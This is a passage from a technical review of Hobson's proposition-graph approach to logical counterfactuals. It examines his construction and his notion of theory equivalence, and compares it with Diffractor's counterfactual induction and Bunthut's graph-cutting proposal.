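3. One rule places any second string β next to the code α of the starting expression. This string is a guess at the code of the target.
4. Other rules carry out the machine's steps. For example, TM1(n(α)) ≡ 1(TM3(α)) means that a head in state 1 that reads a blank writes a 1, moves along and enters state 3. The machine searches for evidence that α and β are equivalent.
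5. If it finds some, it creates a marker called "success", which moves to the outside of the expression. The machine's steps then run in reverse, leaving the original pair with the marker attached, and a final rule turns this into Conv(β).

A computer can list all the proofs in any system whose proofs it can check, so Hobson concludes that every such system can be turned into a graph.

As worded, the theorem only requires equivalent expressions to be connected. One rule per type, making any two expressions of that type equivalent, would be enough, without any of this machinery. The useful claim is that the rules connect two expressions from the original theory exactly when they are equivalent.

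The outline doesn't show this, and some machines would make it false. Suppose the machine wipes its tape whenever it fails on a pair. If it fails both when it starts from 2 with 3 as the guess and when it starts from 3 with 2 as the guess, both computations end with the same blank tape. Since edges work in both directions, a path leads from 2 to the blank tape and back through the other computation to 3. A machine that keeps a record of its steps would avoid such mergers. But β can be any expression of the new type, including one that contains machine heads, and a full proof would have to show that these create no unwanted paths.

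The stronger claim is true, and Bergstra and Tucker proved it 33 years earlier, in work on specifying data types in programming. Their equations work like Hobson's rules, and two expressions count as equal only if the equations prove them equal, which excludes unwanted equivalences. They showed that finitely many equations, using hidden symbols and types, can specify a data type if and only if it is semicomputable, meaning that its true equations are recursively enumerable. They also warned that this is not evident from the familiar equations for computable functions.

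The extra symbols are sometimes unavoidable. Bergstra and Tucker proved that no finite set of equations captures the natural numbers with only 0, "add one" and squaring. With addition and multiplication as hidden symbols, five equations are enough. They left open whether semicomputable types ever need hidden types as well as hidden symbols.

The theorem preserves which statements are connected but not how far apart they are, which limits its use for counterfactuals, and completing the proof would not change this. In Hobson's construction, one step of ordinary reasoning can require running the machine all the way forwards and then backwards, so distance depends heavily on how the machine works.

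### Translations between theories

Part 3 defines a theory as a set of typed symbols and a set of equivalence rules. A translation, which Hobson calls a "transjection", assigns each symbol of one theory a template in the other, with blanks for the symbol's inputs. Replacing every symbol with its template translates a whole expression.

Hobson writes S ≲ T if there is a translation from S to T such that two expressions are connected in S if and only if their translations are connected in T. If S ≲ T and T ≲ S, the theories are equivalent, written S ≈ T. The two translations do not have to be related to each other.

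The formal definition of an edge needs a small correction. Hobson finds the smallest part of two expressions that contains all their differences, then checks whether a rule matches that part. Under a rule 0 × 1 ≡ 0 × 2, this procedure would compare 1 with 2, find no matching rule and miss the edge. The definition should accept a match on any part that contains all their differences.

Hobson's example uses two theories of the integers. Each has the constant 0 and a few symbols that take one input, so an expression is a string of letters ending in 0.

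- T1 has a for +1 and b for −1. Its rules are abα ≡ α and baα ≡ α.
- T2 has f for +2, g for −3 and h for +5. Its rules are fffggα ≡ α, fα ≡ hgα, fhα ≡ hfα and ghα ≡ hgα.

Both graphs have one connected component for each integer. To translate T1 into T2, Hobson replaces a with ffg, which adds 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, and b with fg, which adds 2 − 3 = −1. To translate T2 into T1, he replaces f with aa, g with bbb and h with aaaaa.

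To prove that T1 ≈ T2, Hobson uses a sufficient condition with two parts. Each translation must turn every rule into a path, and translating an expression there and back must give an expression connected to the original. For example, a becomes ffg and then aaaabbb, which three cancellations reduce to a. The first part ensures that connected expressions have connected translations. Conversely, if two translations are connected, translating them back gives connected expressions, and the second part connects each of these to its original, so the originals are connected too.

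### Distance changes under translation

In T1, ab0 is one edge from 0. Its translation, ffgfg0, takes four edges to reach 0 in T2:

- ffghgg0, by replacing the third f with hg
- ffhggg0, by swapping g and h
- fffgg0, by replacing hg with f
- 0, by the first rule

No shorter path exists, because fffgg0 is the only neighbour of 0 and lies three edges from the start.

The other translation, from T2 to T1, can also stretch distances. In T2, fffgg0 is one edge from 0, but in T1 it becomes six a's and six b's followed by 0. Each edge in T1 adds or removes one pair of letters, so reaching 0 takes six edges. The translation can also shrink distances. In T2, fh0 and hf0 are one edge apart, but both become seven a's followed by 0, so the distance between them drops to zero.

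The effect can be arbitrarily large. Take two strings of n f's and n h's, one with all the f's first and the other with all the h's first. Both have the same translation in T1, but the distance between them in T2 grows without limit as n increases. If two finite lists of rules apply to the same expressions, and each rule on either list corresponds to a path of fixed length under the other, distances differ by at most a constant factor. This bound may not hold for translations between theories with different symbols.

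Hobson therefore hopes to consider all theories equivalent to a given one, "weighted by simplicity", so that a counterfactual would not depend on an arbitrary choice of formalism. He expects the result to resemble proof length but to allow more gradual degrees of truth. Part 3 leaves open how to measure simplicity and combine the distances.

### When equivalent theories are not the same

The proposal relies on ≈ to select the right theories. Hobson describes it as a criterion for when two theories are "trivial distortions" of each other, but it is too permissive for that.

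For example, two theories might each have one constant, 0, and no rules. The first has two one-input symbols, a and b, and the second has three, a, b and c. Without rules, every expression is connected only to itself, so a translation satisfies Hobson's definition as long as it never sends two different expressions to the same one.

A translation from the first theory to the second can leave a and b unchanged. A translation back can send a to a, b to ba and c to bba. Each a in the translated string marks the end of one original letter, and the number of b's immediately before it shows which letter it was. Different strings therefore have different translations, and the theories are equivalent in Hobson's sense.

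Yet no two translations between them undo each other. If translating there and back returns every string unchanged, neither translation can delete a letter, since two different strings would then become the same. So a letter can't become two or more letters, because translating back could not shorten them to one. Each of the three letters would therefore have to become one of two letters, and two of the three would become the same letter.

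Logicians draw a similar distinction. Two theories are mutually interpretable if each can be translated into the other so that theorems become theorems. They are bi-interpretable if, roughly, the translations can also be chosen to undo each other. Hobson's ≈ is a form of mutual interpretability that also requires unconnected expressions to stay unconnected. His sufficient condition for ≈ is closer to bi-interpretability and would make a better definition of a trivial distortion. T1 and T2 satisfy this condition, but the two theories without rules do not.

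The weighting would still have two problems under this stricter definition. First, a theory can have many suitable translations, including into itself. In T1, we can translate a as aab and b as abb, which still mean +1 and −1, and leaving every letter unchanged is a suitable translation back. But ab0 becomes aababb0, which is three edges from 0 instead of one. Longer templates of the same kind can make this distance arbitrarily large, so translations would need weights as well as theories.

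Second, Part 3 allows infinitely many rules, so any theory T has an equivalent theory with a separate rule for every pair of expressions that T connects. In that theory, any two different expressions in the same component are one edge apart, so distance carries no information beyond provability. Its description is hardly longer than T's, since it only adds "and connect directly whatever T connects". If simplicity means a short description, this theory would get nearly as much weight as T. Measuring simplicity by the number of rules would exclude it, but would also penalise a theory for listing useful shortcuts.

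## From graph to counterfactual: the missing step and later attempts

Hobson opened Part 1 by promising a procedure for logical counterfactuals "based on something similar to proof length". He ended it by saying that the next post might reach infinite-dimensional vector spaces and explain what the graph has to do with counterfactuals. Part 2 does neither. Part 3 returns to counterfactuals only in its last sentence, where Hobson hopes to weight equivalent theories by simplicity. The series page lists no fourth part, and GreaterWrong shows no comments under any of the three posts, so he did not explain the connection there either.

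Hobson never says what the vector spaces were for. Perhaps he wanted to give every node a number for how true it is. These numbers would form a vector with infinitely many entries, and letting truth spread along the edges from ⊤ would produce the gradual degrees of truth he hopes for in Part 3. This method would need weights on the edges, because rule 6 alone gives ⊤ infinitely many neighbours, one for each statement of the form ¬α ∨ α.

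### Scoring statements by distance

A simpler completion, which Hobson does not propose, uses only distances. Let P be a false statement 1,000 edges from ⊥. To suppose that P is true, add the rule P ≡ ⊤, which joins the true and false components into one. Then score each statement φ by how much closer it is to ⊤ than to ⊥, writing d for distance:

score(φ) = d(φ, ⊥) / (d(φ, ⊤) + d(φ, ⊥))

The new rule brings every statement within 1,004 edges of ⊥. Rule 5 turns φ into φ ∧ ⊤, the new rule turns that into φ ∧ P, and 1,000 more edges lead to φ ∧ ⊥. Rules 2 and 9 then reduce this to ⊥. Applying the same steps to ¬φ inside a negation brings φ within 1,007 edges of ⊤. This is the graph's version of the principle that a contradiction implies everything. If there are no other shortcuts, the scores are as follows.

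| Statement | Distance to ⊤ | Distance to ⊥ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 1,000 | 0.999 |
| ¬P | 1,002 | 2 | 0.002 |
| a truth originally 10 edges from ⊤ | 10 | 1,004 | 0.99 |
| a truth originally 100,000 edges from ⊤, unrelated to P | 1,007 | 1,004 | 0.499 |
| a falsehood originally 100,000 edges from ⊥, unrelated to P | 1,007 | 1,004 | 0.499 |

With the false premise P assumed, truths that are easy to prove still score as true and P's negation scores as almost entirely false, as one would want. But the score doesn't distinguish truths that are hard to prove from falsehoods that are hard to disprove, even when they are unrelated to P, because the route through the contradiction is shorter than any proof that avoids it.

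The result is close to the revised score in *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited*, except that it measures length in edges instead of symbols. It therefore also fails on Eisenstat's second counterexample. If we suppose that the agent takes action a, there is a short path from ⊤ to "a pays 10", so the statement scores close to 1 even when it is wrong.

### Reading consequences off a path

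One could instead leave the graph unchanged and define ψ as a counterfactual consequence of φ if φ ∧ ψ is much closer to φ than φ ∧ ¬ψ is. This definition builds on the fact that φ implies ψ exactly when a path joins φ to φ ∧ ψ.

This is Garrabrant's conjecture again, because the distance from φ to φ ∧ ψ and the distance from ⊤ to φ → ψ differ by at most a constant. Suppose k edges lead from ⊤ to φ → ψ. Rule 5 turns φ into φ ∧ ⊤, those k edges turn the ⊤ into φ → ψ, and the ten-edge modus ponens path then leads to φ ∧ ψ, for a total of k + 11 edges. Conversely, suppose m edges lead from φ to φ ∧ ψ. Rule 6 turns ⊤ into ¬φ ∨ φ, those m edges turn this into ¬φ ∨ (φ ∧ ψ), and a path of fixed length reduces it to ¬φ ∨ ψ, which is φ → ψ.

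The programs in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* are therefore counterexamples to this definition too. In a graph for PA, there is a path from "A() = 1" to "A() = 1 and U() = 0", but none to the intuitive answer, "A() = 1 and U() = 10".

Hobson's plan to weight equivalent theories by simplicity would not help, because his definition of equivalence preserves which expressions are connected. Every theory equivalent to PA has a path to the wrong answer and no path to the right one, so no weighted average of these theories can favor the right answer.

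Eisenstat's other version, which caps the agent's proof search at length n, carries over to proposition graphs less directly. A path with few edges can pass through very long statements, so a cap on symbols does not correspond to a cap on edges. An agent also could not search all paths of at most n edges, because there are infinitely many.

### Counterfactual Induction

Diffractor's *Counterfactual Induction* starts from Garrabrant's conjecture and keeps ordinary proofs. GreaterWrong dates it and two companion posts of proofs to 17 December 2019, about three months after Hobson's Part 3. The main post modifies logical induction, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by running a market. Programs trade shares in the statements, and the algorithm sets prices so that no efficient trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

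Logical induction already provides conditional probabilities, but Diffractor gives two reasons not to use them as counterfactuals. First, the algorithm learns to recognise false statements long before it can disprove them, and gives them tiny probabilities. Traders can then spend very little to distort any probability conditional on such a statement. Second, people do not seem to reason this way. Someone wondering how a lumber shortage in Estonia would affect pencil prices imagines the shortage rather than dividing the probability of both events by the probability of the shortage.

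Let A be a finite set of axioms that includes the false premise. Diffractor's first candidate for the value of φ is

V_A(φ) = (length of the shortest proof of ⊥ from A and φ) / (length of the shortest proof of ⊥ from A).

If A alone takes 1,000 symbols to refute and A with φ takes 50, φ gets 0.05. If φ is unrelated to A, neither φ nor ¬φ makes the contradiction easier to reach, so both get the value 1. This causes a problem in logical induction, where prices settle because traders can profit from pointless swings. When φ and ¬φ are both worth 1, traders can't make that profit, so prices could swing forever. The formula also gives infinity divided by infinity when A and φ are consistent.

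Diffractor therefore treats the ratio as an upper limit and requires the values of φ and ¬φ to add up to 1. Traders can exploit this. Suppose φ and ψ are equivalent but so long that no short proof connects them, and φ is worth 0.2 while ¬ψ is worth 0.3. The market gives φ and ψ the same price p, so ¬ψ costs 1 − p. A bet against a statement pays its price minus its value, so betting against both φ and ¬ψ earns (p − 0.2) + (1 − p − 0.3) = 0.5, whatever p is. To prevent this, equivalent statements must have equal values as well as equal prices.

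The denominator then has to change. Suppose φ and ψ cover all the cases between them, but only a long proof shows this. If each takes 100 symbols to refute while A takes 1,000, their values can total at most 0.2, although one of them must hold. Diffractor replaces the denominator with the length of the shortest refutation of A plus one free statement. This statement can be anything that follows from A by propositional logic alone, such as "φ or ψ". Diffractor also counts proof length so that refutations of φ and ψ combine into a refutation of "φ or ψ" whose length is the sum of the two. The new denominator is at most 200, so the total is no longer limited to 0.2.

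A valuation is now any function from statements to numbers between 0 and 1 that meets five conditions:

- **Proof length.** The value of φ is at most the length of the shortest refutation of A with φ, divided by the new denominator.
- **Equivalence.** Statements that propositional logic proves equivalent given A have the same value.
- **Excluded middle.** V_A(φ) + V_A(¬φ) = 1.
- **Unitarity.** V_A(A) = 1.
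- **Subadditivity.** V_A(φ) + V_A(ψ) ≥ V_A(φ ∨ ψ).

These values need not be probabilities. Diffractor considers four events, exactly one of which happens. For any one, two or three of these events, the statement that one of them happens gets the value 1/2. This satisfies excluded middle and subadditivity. The four statements about three events have values totalling 2, but under any probability distribution their probabilities total 3, because each event appears in three of the statements. If the market's prices were probabilities, a trader who bet against all four statements would always gain 1. So the prices must also be allowed to break the laws of probability.

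Diffractor's second post proves that for any betting strategy that responds continuously to prices, some prices prevent it from gaining under every valuation. These prices also obey monotonicity, meaning a statement never costs more than any of its propositional consequences.

### Whether the five conditions are consistent

Diffractor was fairly sure that some valuation always exists if A is propositionally consistent, but could not show that subadditivity is compatible with the other four conditions. Diffractor therefore asked for counterexamples. The following argument shows that none exist.

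1. Call the upper limit in the proof-length condition a statement's ceiling. Consider every finite list of statements of which at least one must hold if φ does. Give φ the lowest total of ceilings over all such lists, or 1 if that is lower. A list that covers every case has ceilings totalling at least 1, because refutations of its members combine into a refutation of something that follows from A by propositional logic. So A gets the value 1, and the values obey subadditivity and monotonicity.
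2. The values of φ and ¬φ now add up to at least 1, but perhaps to more. Lower the values as far as possible while preserving unitarity, subadditivity and monotonicity. Zorn's lemma, a standard tool for infinite collections, guarantees an assignment that cannot go any lower.
3. In that assignment, φ and ¬φ add up to exactly 1. If they added up to 1 + δ, one could lower φ by δ, and lower any other statement ψ that exceeded the new value of φ plus the value of "ψ and not φ". All three properties would survive, so the assignment could have gone lower after all.

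The five conditions imply that valuations are monotone, though Diffractor also thought they could violate monotonicity. If φ implies ψ by propositional logic, then "not φ or ψ" has value 1. By subadditivity, the values of ¬φ and ψ add up to at least 1. Since the value of ¬φ is 1 minus the value of φ, the value of ψ is at least that of φ. The main lemma of the third post, which matches each valuation with a monotone one that is nowhere higher, is then immediate because each valuation can be matched with itself.

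### How the two approaches differ

Diffractor does not count propositional steps, whereas Hobson's graph counts each one as an edge. Diffractor therefore has to exclude premises such as p ∧ ¬p, which propositional logic alone refutes. The distance score can accept this premise but gives little information about it. The premise lies four edges from ⊥, so supposing it true brings every statement within eight edges of ⊥.

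Diffractor's construction goes much further towards an algorithm, but it does not give a single answer because its conditions usually allow many valuations. The lengths in those conditions also still depend on the chosen proof system, a problem that Part 3 of Hobson's series at least tries to address.

Neither approach avoids Eisenstat's second counterexample. Let A contain the premise that the agent takes action a, and the axiom that if PA proves a yields 10, then a yields 10. A proof of a few lines then refutes "a yields 0", while refuting A itself takes a very long proof. The proof-length condition pushes the value of "a yields 0" close to 0, even when a would yield 0.

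### Cutting the graph

Bunthut's *Towards a Formalisation of Logical Counterfactuals* builds directly on Hobson's graph, but uses its shape instead of its distances. Its approach is modeled on the cut in a causal diagram, for which Eisenstat thought logic had no good analogue.

Hobson's graph has no causes and effects to separate, because its edges have no direction and its paths form loops. Changing one statement achieves nothing, since any proof that used it can go through its double negation instead. Bunthut therefore changes a whole set of statements at once:

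1. To ask whether φ would hold, choose a set C that every path from ⊤ to φ must pass through. C should contain no more statements than it needs for this.
2. Decide for each statement in C whether to keep it or replace it with its negation.
3. Block every inference that leads into C from statements provable without it. The ban covers any use of the same rule on the same expressions, wherever it occurs.
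4. Add the chosen versions of the statements in C, and see whether they lead to φ or to ¬φ.

Cutting the graph is meant to stop an agent from "outthinking" the counterfactual, which means proving the truth again by another route and reaching a contradiction. Bunthut thinks this could also explain why a logical inductor often gives sensible counterfactual answers if it runs only briefly. When φ is closer to the false premise than to the axioms, the algorithm probably finds the path from the premise first. Cutting the graph would ensure that it never finds the path from the axioms.

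Bunthut got stuck on how to choose C. People ask what would follow if one statement were true, but the proposal changes a whole set of statements and has no rule for getting from the statement to the set. The choice matters a great deal because nothing prevents C from lying right next to φ. It could contain ¬¬φ, for example, and negating that leads almost directly to ¬φ whatever the original premise was. Bunthut suggests looking for restrictions on C, perhaps from the game in which the question arises, and then proving that all remaining choices give the same answer. The premise alone might not determine an answer.

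Darmani, commenting on the post, called the single-premise requirement a superficial matter of formalism. He was working on counterfactuals in the logic of programming languages and had met similar obstacles. Bunthut replied that the restriction matters. If every inference has one premise, anything derived beyond C has come through C. An inference with two premises could combine a statement from beyond the cut with a truth from before it, and the separation might fail.

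Bunthut is right about the danger, but single-premise rules do not remove it. In Hobson's graph, rule 5 can attach a ⊤ to any statement beyond the cut, and that ⊤ can be transformed into a theorem from before the cut, which joins the two premises in one conjunction. The ban in step 3 protects against this by stopping the attached ⊤ from being transformed into a member of C, since any path from ⊤ to C has to use a blocked inference.

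Bunthut also objected to a paper that Darmani had recommended, in which agents who see a deviation from the expected strategy assume there will be no more. A proof system that worked this way would derive "not X" the first time it would otherwise have derived X, and then continue as normal. It would soon derive X anyway and reach a contradiction.

### Hobson's later question

Around the turn of 2025, Hobson returned to the subject with a question on LessWrong titled *How counterfactual are logical counterfactuals?* He imagines a function f that assigns each statement a number between 0 and 1 for how true it would be if some false statement were true. He then asks how to compute f in general, which the 2019 series had set out to explain.

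His main example supposes that Fermat's Last Theorem is false. He expects f to assign "2 + 2 = 4" a value above 0.9 and to rate trivial rewordings of the theorem as mostly false. He is less sure how f would handle the counterexample that would have to exist. It might concentrate its confidence on a specific one, such as 14³ + 26³ = 29³, or spread it over many candidates. It might also behave as if the counterexample were a non-standard number, an object that obeys the axioms of arithmetic but is larger than every ordinary number.

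The distance score described above would meet the first two expectations, because the refutation of the premise is very long. It would also reject 14³ + 26³ = 29³, since calculating both sides (20,320 and 24,389) is much quicker than refuting the premise. But an equation so large that checking it takes at least as long as refuting the premise would score about 0.5. There could be infinitely many such equations, and if at most one of them could be the counterexample, no probability distribution could give each of them 0.5.

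Hobson's other example is an agent that considers defecting in a prisoner's dilemma. In the counterfactual where it defects, its exact copies presumably defect too, as does anyone who predicts it by running its code. It is less clear whether all agents with the same decision theory defect. If the counterfactual extends further, perhaps early humans defected against one another and died out, leaving a world without people. Hobson observes that work on logical counterfactuals uses toy problems in which everything is either an exact simulation of the agent or completely different from it, and that he has seen no clear account of agents that are merely similar.

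One reply argued that the prisoner's dilemma does not need logical counterfactuals, because two agents can make different choices in the same situation without contradiction. That is true of agents in general, but two copies of a deterministic program that receive the same input must make the same choice.

According to the same reply, logical counterfactuals make sense only for an agent that lacks the resources to find out whether the premise is true. DragonGod had proposed a similar criterion in a sketch that GreaterWrong dates to October 2022. In that sketch, an agent may suppose that a statement is true unless it knows the statement is false, and it traces the consequences through a graph of what it knows. Once it learns that the statement is false, the counterfactual is no longer valid. This rule avoids deriving everything from a contradiction, but it excludes many cases that a theory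 should cover. For example, anyone who knows that Fermat's Last Theorem was proved in the 1990s could no longer ask Hobson's question about it.
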